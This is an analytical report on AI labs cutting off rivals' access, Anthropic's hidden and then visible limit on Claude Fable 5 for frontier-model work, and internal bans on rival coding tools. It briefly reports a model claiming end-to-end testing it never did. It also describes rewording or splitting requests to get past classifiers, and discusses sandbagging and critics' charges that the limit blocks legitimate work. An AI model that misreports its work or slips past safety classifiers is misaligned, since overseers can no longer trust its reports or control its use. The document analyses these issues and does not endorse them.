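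Anthropic responded differently from OpenAI. Within hours, it said it planned to provide more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to a Reuters report carried by Slashdot's *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026). In January it had blocked xAI's engineers from using Claude in Cursor. But by August it was renting large amounts of computing capacity from SpaceX, so a dispute over Cursor would have been awkward.

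OpenAI never carried out its threat. When the 12 November deadline arrived, OpenAI extended it, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said that the agreement strengthens protections on how SpaceX can use its models and their outputs, and that "important technical progress" by the two teams made the agreement possible. It described the protections only in general terms.

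### Google's cap on Meta

Around March 2026, Google told Meta that it couldn't supply all the Gemini capacity Meta had asked to buy, which disrupted and delayed some of Meta's internal AI projects. The Financial Times reported this in June, citing people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to its story carried by Hiru News. Meta was affected most because its demand was exceptionally high, but several other Google customers also received less than they wanted, which makes a real shortage more likely than a pretext for restricting a rival.

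Even so, the cap affected work that Google had no evident wish to obstruct. The Next Web's *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (2026) reports that Meta had been using Gemini for content moderation and safety processes, as well as for customer service and advertising tools. Content moderation, which means finding and removing harmful posts, is different from testing whether an AI model is safe, but a shortage would affect both equally because all requests use the same computers. Meta told its staff to use the models more efficiently and began moving work to its own model, Muse Spark.

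### How the threat of a cut-off changes behaviour

Customers can start planning for a cutoff before they lose access. On 5 January 2026, Truell called an emergency meeting at Cursor and told staff that the company had to build its own model, according to The Executive Brief's *Michael Truell told Cursor to cancel meetings*, which relies on employees' accounts. Cursor depended heavily on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's Claude Code was quickly winning over the same developers. By July, Cursor and SpaceX's AI division had released Grok 4.5 together. Cursor probably had other reasons too, since a company that sells other companies' models has to share its revenue with the companies that make them. But if customers respond to the threat of a cutoff by building their own models, suppliers that try to hold back competitors may face more competition.

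European rules on switching between cloud providers protect customers who choose to leave, but not those whose provider cuts them off, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*. When a lab stops supplying a product, users can sometimes connect their own accounts with the lab, but this restores only part of the product. Several of Cursor's most convenient features need model access that runs through Cursor itself, according to Popular AI (2026) in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*.

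A lab that sells its models through a coding tool such as Cursor can shut out a competitor's staff even if the competitor has no contract with the lab, provided the tool's maker helps identify them. VentureBeat's sources say Cursor played a pivotal role in discovering xAI's use of Claude. The lab can also cut off the whole tool, as happened to Windsurf, but then developers with no connection to the dispute lose access to the model through it.

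Safety researchers at a rival lab who share an account or a contract with the lab's engineers can lose access to a model because of what the engineers did with it. They are especially vulnerable to a sudden cut-off, because a long series of tests loses much of its value if they can't run the latest tests on the same model as the earlier ones. OpenAI gave Cursor two and a half months' notice, whereas xAI's engineers apparently learned of their cut-off when Claude stopped responding. A cautious team would keep copies of its transcripts and repeat important tests on open-weight models.

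The threat of losing access could also make researchers more cautious about what they publish. None of these suppliers gave a critical safety report as its reason for cutting anyone off. But a lab that needs a rival's goodwill to test its model has some incentive to soften the results, and outsiders would rarely find out if it did.

### The supplier's side

Suppliers have good reason to worry about distillation. Musk admitted in court that xAI had "partially" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, and called the practice industry standard. OpenAI gave the same defence for comparing Claude with its own models, although a comparison doesn't transfer abilities as training does. Closing a distiller's account is quicker than suing and at least makes it harder to continue. When computing capacity is scarce, closing the account also frees some for other customers.

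There is also a safety argument for being able to revoke access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that open-weight models are harder to keep safe because their developers can't withdraw access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse after release. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that supporters of open-weight models consider this an advantage, since no single company controls who can use them. Amodei is right that hosting a model gives its supplier a way to stop a dangerous user. But the suppliers in these cases revoked access mainly to deal with competitors, except in the ban on Chinese-owned companies, for which Anthropic has substantial security reasons.

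The argument from distillation is strong against xAI, if the reports about its training are accurate. It is weaker against OpenAI, because Anthropic publicly accused it of using Claude Code, not of training on Claude's answers. Against Windsurf, the argument rests on what a future owner might have done. OpenAI's fear about Cursor was also about the future, but the record of SpaceX's companies made it more credible, and OpenAI eventually settled for stronger protections. If those protections work, they are a better remedy than a cut-off, because developers keep access to the models and OpenAI keeps some control over what SpaceX does with the answers.

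## Limits built into the model: the case of Claude Fable 5

A supplier can make its model less useful for one kind of work instead of cutting off a rival's access. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. A limit built into the model restricts even customers who agree to the competing-use clause in Anthropic's contract without intending to follow it. Anthropic hid the limit from users at first. A day later, after an outcry from AI researchers, it stopped hiding the limit but kept it in place.

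### The hidden version

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted partners. Most of Fable's new safeguards were visible to users. When a classifier flagged a request about hacking or dangerous biology, for example, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), under 5% of sessions triggered a safeguard.

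Anthropic handled requests about frontier model development differently. Its examples were pretraining pipelines (which prepare and feed in the text from which a new model first learns), distributed training infrastructure (software that spreads training over many chips), and machine learning chip design. Fable 5 would still answer such requests itself, but less well, and Anthropic wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". The passage was on page 13 of a 319-page system card. The programmer Simon Willison quoted it the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), including the three methods Anthropic named for weakening the answers.

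Prompt modification is the simplest method. The supplier's software changes the user's prompt before it reaches the model, perhaps by adding an instruction to keep the answer general. The user sees only the original request and a vague reply.

Steering vectors alter a model's internal calculations, which represent each piece of text as a long list of numbers. Researchers can record these lists while the model handles two contrasting sets of examples, such as expert code and careless code, and take the average difference between them as a direction, *v*. While the model is answering, they replace an internal list *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α controls how strongly the change shifts the model towards one kind of behaviour or, if α is negative, away from it. The weights stay the same, so a supplier can steer one request without affecting the next.

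Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on to a model's weights. In a common form, engineers leave a large table of weights *W* unchanged, train two thin tables, *B* and *A*, and use *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, two thin tables of width 8 contain about 65,000 numbers in total, compared with almost 17 million in *W*. A supplier could train an add-on that makes the model worse at designing training systems and use it only for flagged requests.

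Anthropic gave these as examples and didn't disclose which it used. Its early prototypes were less precise than it wanted. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, as revised on 11 June, the prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in Mythos 5. Anthropic found no increase in those signs with the version it launched.

Anthropic originally estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, but the revised card gives no estimate. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would affect 30% or more of their requests. They probably send much more than average, which would make the share smaller, but an organisation that trains models can still infer very little about its own risk from the overall figure.

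### The reversal

Late on Wednesday 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the limit visible, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did, and API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), a spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false alarms while Anthropic refined the classifiers.

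The warning follows from Anthropic's reason for hiding the limit, which the company's developer account posted on Twitter and Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Users who can see each fallback can keep rewording a request until it gets through, so the supplier has to flag a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. A hidden limit gives users nothing to adjust to, so the supplier can flag a narrower range. Anthropic also wanted to release the model quickly, and a visible safeguard that could withstand probing would have taken longer to build.

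In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz partly accepts this reasoning. He thinks Anthropic was trying to inconvenience as few people as possible and had legitimate reasons to keep others from developing frontier models with Fable. But he considers the secrecy a serious mistake, because users can't work with a model that may be quietly altering its answers under unknown rules. He rates Anthropic highly for reversing so quickly, but much lower for its explanation.

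Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) also points out that Anthropic changed only the disclosure. It wrongly describes the restriction's first version as a quiet switch to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 answered the affected requests itself, with its abilities reduced.

### What applies now

The visible limit is still in force. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page covering Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, lists "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks" among the requests that trigger a fallback. The examples are distributed training infrastructure, chip design, and kernels (the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on a chip) for certain non-standard chips. Pretraining pipelines are no longer among the examples, though Anthropic may still restrict them.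 Flagged requests go to Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, and the user sees which model answered.

A reader of the later launch documents could easily miss the limit on AI development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, has no section on novel safeguards like the one in the Fable 5 card, and its introduction gives only biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted areas. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, mentions the same two. Mowshowitz (2026) also mentions these two in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, when he explains from the 5.2 system card how the two versions of that model differ. The limit on AI development is now a minor item in the documentation, and articles that describe it as hidden are out of date.

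On the API, Fable doesn't switch models unless the customer has asked for that. It refuses the request and returns the category "frontier_llm", which Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* defines as requests that could help to develop competing models. Anthropic warns that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger this category. It charges for these refusals, even when the model has produced no output, to make large-scale probing of the safeguards expensive. A researcher therefore also pays when Fable refuses a harmless request.

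### The argument for the limit, and the objections

Anthropic's case for the limit, whether hidden or visible, comes down to four claims, although the company doesn't set them out as a list:

1. Current models speed up AI development.
2. A rival that gets this help may build models as dangerous as Anthropic's, with weaker safeguards.
3. A limit in the model stops developers who would ignore the contract.
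4. The useful work lost matters less than the danger avoided.

Willison doubted that models speed up AI development enough to justify these limits, and said recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, still felt like science fiction to him. The Fable 5 card partly supports his view. In it, Anthropic reported that it had seen no sustained doubling of its rate of AI progress that it could attribute to AI, and that Mythos 5 didn't seem close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. In one of the card's examples, the model reported that it had tested a piece of work end to end when it hadn't.

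But a speed-up of less than double could still matter, and newer evidence gives Anthropic's position more support. According to Mowshowitz, the independent evaluator METR estimated in November that AI was making AI research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. A rival using Fable would presumably gain less, since it doesn't have Anthropic's internal tools or knowledge of the model.

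Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, challenged the idea that the danger comes from rivals. He argued that if the lab with the best model wants to slow AI down, it should stop using that model for its own frontier research and let everyone else use it. The frontier then wouldn't advance, "by definition". Anthropic, he said, was doing the reverse, which moved the frontier forward and widened its own lead. Howard doesn't want AI research to slow down, but was testing whether Anthropic's position was consistent.

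His proposal would work only for a while, because a lab just behind Anthropic could use Anthropic's best model to overtake it and then advance the frontier itself. His complaint about consistency is stronger. Anthropic says it is concerned about the overall pace of AI development, yet its own researchers use the unrestricted model. Anthropic can reply that it takes more care than its rivals would, but that is its own assessment of itself.

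A lab with excellent safeguards also gets the same fallback as one with none, because the classifiers assess the subject of a request. If carelessness were the only concern, one might expect Anthropic to exempt developers who could show that their safeguards were good. It already runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and life-sciences researchers.

This gap makes it easier to suspect a commercial motive. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the measure looked much more like Anthropic protecting its competitive position than like safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told his followers that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic may well have had both motives and that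 the commercial one is legitimate too. He is right that a selfish motive wouldn't make Anthropic's argument false, but it does mean that outsiders should give less weight to the company's own estimate of the danger. Anthropic itself says it is uncertain how severe the risk is.

The claim about enforcement is the strongest of the four. Despite Anthropic's ban, developers in China buy access to Claude through resellers on Taobao and Telegram, sometimes at a tenth of the list price, according to Oxford China Policy Lab research cited by The Next Web. A classifier checks their requests like anyone else's. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Chinese developers might now find it "nearly impossible" to speed up their own models with Anthropic's latest one. But he was judging a safeguard at most three days old, and Anthropic had warned that people can probe visible safeguards. A patient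 rival could also divide a large project into pieces that each look harmless.

Even with a perfect classifier, a rival would still get help from the fallback model, Opus 4.8. How much worse that help is depends on the task. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, Fable 5 scored 95% and Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%. On the Diamond subset of FrontierCode, a harder coding test, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. The limit therefore probably makes little difference to routine engineering but a large difference to the most difficult work.

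Several critics thought Anthropic was undercounting the useful work that would be lost. Lambert accepted that the limit would affect few users, but he argued that they include people who study and spread AI outside the big labs, and that their work makes the technology safer. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that people developing AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease would lose help with the AI part of their work. His examples may be exaggerated, since Anthropic expects the classifiers not to affect the vast majority of AI research. But he and Lambert are right that the share of traffic affected doesn't measure the value of the work.

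Mowshowitz answers complaints about Fable's safeguards by arguing that Anthropic was never going to give everyone Mythos 5, so users should compare a Fable that sometimes hands over to Opus with having Opus all the time. This is a good reply for hacking and biology, because Anthropic had held back its Mythos-class models since April over their hacking ability. It is less convincing for AI development, because nothing suggests that Anthropic would have kept Fable 5 off the market over a risk whose severity it was unsure of. The realistic alternative may have been the same model without the limit on AI development.

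### What a hidden limit does to a test

Lambert objected even more strongly to the secrecy than to the limit. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI". Mowshowitz considers some of this outrage selective, since every AI company suppresses some kinds of output in ways that users can't see. For testing, though, a hidden switch that weakens some answers differs from training a model to avoid certain topics. Trained avoidance is part of the model, so a test measures it along with everything else. A hidden switch puts two models under one name, and the tester doesn't know which of them answered.

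Suppose a tester gives a model 200 machine-learning problems, 20 of which are in the restricted area. Without any limit, the model would solve 80% of the 200. A hidden limit reduces its success on the 20 restricted problems from 80% to 30%. With a visible fallback, an older model takes over those 20 problems and solves 60% of them.

| | Solved of the 180 unrestricted problems | Solved of the 20 restricted problems | Score |
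|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 144 | 16 | 80% |
| Hidden limit | 144 | 6 | 75% |
| Visible fallback | 144 | 12, by the older model | 78% |

The score falls by the share of problems affected multiplied by the fall in the success rate on them. Here that is 0.10 × 0.50, or five percentage points, which lowers the score from 80% to 75%. If a competing model scores 77%, the hidden limit reverses the ranking, and the tester can't tell whether the model is weaker or restricted. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the limit affects the same problems each time. Sorting the results by subject might show that the model does badly on chip design, but so do plenty of unrestricted models. A comparison with Mythos 5 might settle the question, but few testers have access to it.

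The same formula shows why the limit could distort test results even though it affected only 0.03% of traffic. A general benchmark might contain no restricted problems, but a test of whether a model can automate AI research could consist largely of them. In this example, the score on such a test would fall from 80% towards 30%. Safety researchers run these tests because a model that can speed up its own development might be dangerous. The hidden limit would have made Fable 5 look weakest in the ability Anthropic considered worrying enough to restrict.

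Safety researchers also look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A hidden limit imposed by the supplier produces much the same results, so a tester could mistake one for the other. Anthropic sees a risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI developers on its own initiative. A developer that received weakened answers from Fable 5 would have had trouble telling whether Claude or Anthropic's policy was responsible.

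The visible fallback solves most of this problem. In the example, the tester knows which twenty problems the older model answered and can report that Fable solved 144 of the other 180, or 80%. The tester doesn't know how Fable would have done on the twenty, which may be harder than the rest, but its unrestricted score must be between 72%, if it would have failed all of them, and 82%, if it would have solved them all. With a hidden limit, the tester can't calculate this range without knowing which problems were affected.

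In Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Safeguards handed 20.9% of Fable's attempts to Opus partway through. If those attempts had been typical, Fable should have scored about 86.9%. The lower score could mean that the flagged tasks were unusually hard for Opus, that switching models mid-task hurts performance, or just that the scores are noisy. Anthropic doesn't break the fallbacks down by safeguard, and many of them may have concerned cybersecurity. They reduced Anthropic's lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 83.4%, from 4.6 points to 0.9. Because Anthropic published the share of attempts that fell back, readers can see why Fable trails Mythos.

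The gap can be much smaller. The current model, Fable 5.2, scores 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific work with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Testers still have to handle the visible version with care. After a fallback on the API, later turns of the same conversation can go straight to the older model, Opus, for about an hour. According to Anthropic, those turns don't contain the marker that normally shows a switch, although each response still names the model that produced it. In a streamed answer, Opus may continue text that Fable began, so the tester gets one answer from two models. The classifiers also check files and search results that the model reads, so a test document can trigger a fallback even if the question wouldn't. The safest method is probably to leave automatic fallback off, count refusals separately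 and record the model's name with every answer.

### Effects on alignment researchers

No alignment researcher seems to have published a case in which Fable 5's limits spoiled or prevented a safety experiment. The closest to documented harm is a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Fable 5 was degrading its work on GPU inference (running trained models on graphics chips). That work is engineering research rather than safety research, and a firm that knows hidden limits exist can easily mistake an ordinary bad answer for a deliberately degraded one.

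The lack of cases is weak evidence that the hidden version did no harm, because anyone affected would have had trouble noticing. But it also had little time to do harm, since Anthropic announced the change the day after the release and suspended access to the model on 12 June under an unrelated government order. The limit may have worried many more people than it affected. Mowshowitz argues that if a large share of organisations start to suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looks odd, this does more damage than a visible switch in ten times as many cases.

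The visible limit probably affects a small part of alignment research. Someone who questions a model, grades its answers or fine-tunes a small open-weight model has little reason to ask about distributed training or chip design. Researchers who train large models, or write low-level code to run experiments on unusual chips, are more likely to trigger it. Anthropic said in September that false alarms were rarer for AI development, biology and distillation than for its other categories, but it gave no figures. Biologists whose work Fable blocks can apply for verified access, but Anthropic mentions no such programme for AI researchers, who can report a mistaken block and continue with Opus 5.

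## Labs that keep their own staff off rival tools, and the cost in output

A company that bars its engineers from a rival's tools usually forgoes a product it could buy. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and ByteDance have all imposed such bars in some form since 2025. Most of their rules cover one tool, one division or one class of document, and few are complete bans. Google and Amazon loosened theirs during 2026.

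### The bans, company by company

Google's ban predates the April 2026 press reports. In a June email, apparently from 2025, engineering vice president Megan Kacholia told software engineers to use only Google's own models for coding and to get management's approval before using outside AI tools for other work, according to TelecomLive's *Google tells software engineers that they need permission to…*. By April, employees with a business case could request an exception, a former employee told Bloomberg in the article that The Star carried. The Google DeepMind teams that used Claude Code included people working on Gemini, internal applications and open-source models.

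This arrangement caused resentment among engineers who didn't have Claude. *Google DeepMind engineers are allowed to use Claude for coding* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reports that one proposed solution was to take it away from everyone, and that several DeepMind engineers threatened to leave over the idea. Shopifreaks is a newsletter summarising other outlets, so the threats are thinly sourced. In September, Google instead gave more engineers access to Claude Opus 5, according to *Google Lets Engineers Use Claude for Coding as Gemini Remains the Default* (Abdullahi, 2026). They use the model through Antigravity, Google's own coding platform, and have quotas. It isn't clear whether Google still bans the Claude Code tool.

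Meta's limits, reported in June 2026, apply to its applied AI engineering division. According to The Information, the memo that paused some tasks warned that rivals' output in Meta's training data could cause "serious escalations with partner companies". Meta has since discouraged Claude Code much more widely. Kanchwala's *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool* reports that the number of employees using Claude Code fell from about 60,000 earlier in the year to about 30,000 by October. The article attributes the drop mostly to Meta nudging employees towards its own tools, Muse Code and MetaCode.

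Alibaba banned Claude Code at work in July 2026 and told staff to use its own coding platform, Qoder, according to a person cited in AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026). Days earlier, developers had found that Claude Code checked users' time zones and proxy settings and inserted subtle markers into the prompts it sent to Anthropic. An Anthropic employee said this was an experiment, begun in March, to stop unauthorised resellers and distillation. In June, Anthropic had accused Alibaba of the largest distillation attack it knew of.

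ByteDance introduced a narrower rule in November. It blocks outside AI tools from every code repository and internal document that the company classifies as L4, a high level of sensitivity, according to 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动限制员工用个人账号通过Claude、Codex等外部AI工具访问内部资料* (2026). The rule targets employees who use Claude or Codex through accounts they bought themselves. Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese-owned companies, so neither ByteDance nor Alibaba could restore proper access to Claude by lifting its own ban.

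Microsoft went from encouraging Claude Code to restricting it in about six months. In December 2025, it gave the tool to thousands of employees, including designers and project managers who had never programmed, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses and pushes developers back*. In May 2026, news broke that the division responsible for Windows, Outlook and Teams would have to stop using it by the end of June and switch to GitHub Copilot CLI, Microsoft's own coding agent. The division would still have access to Anthropic's models through Copilot CLI.

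On 10 June, Reuters relayed a report that Microsoft was also limiting employees' use of Claude Fable 5 while its lawyers studied Anthropic's new data retention requirements. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees*, calls this a temporary ban. Microsoft has a firmer rule against DeepSeek, whose products employees may not use. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, cited data security and Chinese propaganda as the reasons, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*. Microsoft said in the autumn that it was directing staff to Copilot but that engineers could still choose other models.

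Amazon marked Codex "Do Not Use" in October 2025 after assessing it for about six months, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). It briefly gave Claude Code the same label, but removed the label after a reporter asked about it. In a November memo, Amazon recommended its own tool, Kiro, and said it would not support additional outside tools. Teams then needed formal approval to use Claude Code on production code. About 1,500 employees backed a call for Amazon to adopt Claude Code formally, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (2026).

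Amazon gave way about six months after the memo and offered staff both Claude Code and Codex, running on Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models. Tangermann, in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*, quotes an employee who had pointed out that customers would ask why they should trust a tool Amazon hadn't approved for its own staff.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem to have comparable rules, or at least none is public. OpenAI's technical staff used Claude Code until Anthropic stopped them, and Anthropic's researchers have used GPT-5.1 as a testing tool. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees use Codex. As The Next Web points out, OpenAI doesn't say whether it encourages them to, and a company that sells a coding tool isn't a typical user of it.

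### Five reasons, and how to check them

The reasons companies give, or reporters attribute to them, fall into five groups: leaks of secrets, breach of the supplier's terms, contamination of training data, cost, and dogfooding, which means having staff use the company's own product so that they find and fix its faults. One way to check a stated reason is to compare the company's actual rule with the rule that reason would call for. A general dislike of outside technology, known as not-invented-here, could be behind any of the five.

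A company worried about leaks would base its rule on how sensitive the material is and what the supplier keeps. ByteDance's rule fits this well, and the manager responsible, Hong Dingkun, told staff that a leak of material at level L3 or above would have very serious consequences. Microsoft's limit on Fable 5 also fits, because it followed a change in Anthropic's retention terms and singled out the model they applied to. Google's original ban fits less well, because Google resells Claude on its own cloud and could presumably have arranged a secure route for its engineers much earlier, as Amazon eventually did with Bedrock. Google has since opened access through Antigravity, which suggests that the route can be safe enough for at least some code.

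Bans can also make leaks worse. An engineer who can't use Claude at work may turn to a personal account, where the employer has no contract with the supplier and no record of what the engineer sent. xAI's engineers reportedly did this after Anthropic cut them off. ByteDance avoids some of this risk by blocking access at the document level, so it doesn't have to rely on employees to obey the ban.

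If the aim is to respect the supplier's terms, the rule should mainly restrict people who build models, and the company should drop it once the supplier gives permission. Meta's limits fit the first expectation, since they cover the division building competing tools. Checking whether Meta drops the limits when it has permission would require its contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI, which may contain exceptions. A rule with this purpose should also allow most safety evaluations, because the suppliers' standard terms probably permit those that don't involve jailbreaks.

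Contamination is a separate concern from breach of contract, although Meta's memo linked the two. A lab might want a rival's text out of its training data even if the rival didn't mind. A model trained on Claude's answers may pick up Claude's habits and mistakes, making it harder for its developers to tell which of its abilities came from their own methods. A lab with this worry would be equally careful about its own models' output where it wants human judgement, and OpenAI seems to be. Contractors on ChatGPT-related projects reportedly lost their places after using AI to complete evaluation tasks, and their rules prohibit even ChatGPT, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026).

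If Meta recorded which tool wrote each file, it could check its own data, let engineers use Claude Code freely, and filter out its output before training. Without such records, pausing the work is a sensible temporary measure, but the lack of records isn't a good reason for a permanent ban.

Microsoft's deadline for giving up Claude Code, 30 June, was also the last day of its financial year. Windows Central's *Microsoft cancels Claude Code licenses, shifting developers to GitHub Copilot CLI* concludes that money probably drove the decision. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem*, treats the decision as a sign that AI can cost more than the employees it assists. According to Kanchwala, Microsoft had been on course to spend $1 billion this year on Anthropic's technology for internal use, and has since cut that projection by a third.

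A company that cared only about cost would give each team a budget and let it choose its own tools. Google's quotas on Claude come close to that. The company would also count the cost of running its in-house tool, which uses chips that could be serving paying customers. Kiro and Copilot CLI rely partly on Anthropic's models, so switching to them doesn't eliminate the bill for Claude altogether.

Amazon openly gave dogfooding as a reason, telling engineers in a memo that "we use your feedback to aggressively improve" the company's tools. Rajesh Jha, the Microsoft executive in charge of the division that gave up Claude Code, similarly called Copilot CLI "a product we can help shape directly with GitHub". One could test this reason by looking at whether engineers' complaints lead to fixes, and whether engineers keep using their company's tool once they have a choice. When Amazon lifted its restrictions,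 a spokesperson said that 83% of its engineers were using Kiro. That is weak evidence that they would keep using it, because they had hardly had time to switch, and someone who opens Kiro once a week might count as a user.

ByteDance denied that it was trying to promote its own tools. Hong said that forcing people to use a product by banning the alternatives works very badly. Meta's experience suggests that pressure well short of a ban can get tens of thousands of people to switch tools, although switching doesn't show that they work better with the new one.

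Alibaba's ban is the hardest to classify. A company has reason to distrust a tool that secretly marks its employees' prompts. But Anthropic added the markers to catch unauthorized users, and the ban also makes it harder for Anthropic to find them at Alibaba. The ban came a few weeks after Anthropic's public accusation, so pride may also have been a motive.

### What experiments have measured

No published study seems to have measured how much an internal ban on rival tools reduces an AI lab's output. The closest evidence comes from experiments that compare programmers who have an AI tool with programmers who have none, which is a much bigger difference than that between a lab's own tool and a rival's.

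METR ran the best-known of these experiments in early 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for about five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which ones could be done with AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and they took 19% longer than when it was not (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer).

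This finding is out of date because coding agents have improved enormously since then, but the developers' misjudgment of their own speed is still relevant. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. A petition with 1,500 supporters therefore shows that Amazon's engineers wanted Claude Code, but it is weak evidence of how much more they would have produced with it.

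METR started a second experiment in August 2025 and described the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers who had returned from the first study took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because the tasks where AI would have helped most were the most likely to be missing. Many developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

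*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) combines a larger set of experiments, run at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company, which gave an early version of GitHub Copilot to a random selection of developers. Among nearly 4,900 developers, those with Copilot completed about 26% more tasks, though the standard error was about ten percentage points. Microsoft was testing its own tool on its own staff, but the comparison group had no AI tool, so the trial doesn't show what Microsoft would have gained or lost by choosing a rival's.

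Microsoft and Meta could probably better estimate the cost in output with data they already have. Microsoft let its engineers use Claude Code and Copilot CLI side by side for about six months, partly to "benchmark the tools in real engineering workflows", Jha said. Meta could compare teams before and after they switched. Neither company has published such a comparison. Simple counts of code wouldn't be enough, because producing code faster doesn't raise productivity in proportion, as The Next Web notes in discussing OpenAI's Codex figures.

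METR's November 2026 estimate of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic also doesn't measure the output lost by keeping staff off rival tools, because it covers AI assistance as a whole.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how large the loss might be. Suppose that, without AI, a share *s* of a project's time goes on coding, and that a tool makes coding *a* times as fast. With the tool, the project takes

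1 − *s* + *s*/*a*

of its original time. If coding takes 60% of the time and the rival's tool speeds it up 1.5 times, the project takes 0.4 + 0.6/1.5 = 0.80 of its original time. With a house tool that speeds coding up 1.3 times, it takes 0.4 + 0.6/1.3 = 0.86. Dividing the unrounded second figure by the first gives 1.077, so the project takes about 7.7% longer with the house tool. These speed-ups are invented for illustration.

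The table shows how the result changes with the quality of the lab's own tool and the amount of coding in the project. In every case, the rival's tool speeds up coding by a factor of 1.5.

| Speed-up from the house tool | Coding is 20% of the project | Coding is 60% | Coding is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no help at all) | 7.1% longer | 25.0% longer | 42.9% longer |
| 1.2 | 3.6% longer | 12.5% longer | 21.4% longer |
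| 1.3 | 2.2% longer | 7.7% longer | 13.2% longer |
| 1.4 | 1.0% longer | 3.6% longer | 6.1% longer |
| 1.5 | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| 1.6 | 0.9% shorter | 3.1% shorter | 5.4% shorter |

A lab that bans rival tools loses far less output if it has a decent tool of its own than if it has none. Halving the gap between the lab's tool and the rival's roughly halves the loss. If the lab's tool is better, the ban doesn't reduce output on average, though it still hurts engineers whose tasks suit the rival's tool.

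Today's agents are probably much faster than these figures assume, but that doesn't necessarily increase the loss. Suppose the rival's tool made coding 3 times as fast and the house tool made it 2.6 times as fast, the same ratio as before. With coding at 60%, the project would take only 5.1% longer with the house tool, because coding would take up a smaller share of the total time. The loss would grow again if agents also took over the planning, analysis and writing that the formula counts as other work, because *s* would then in effect be close to 1 and a worse agent would slow down almost everything.

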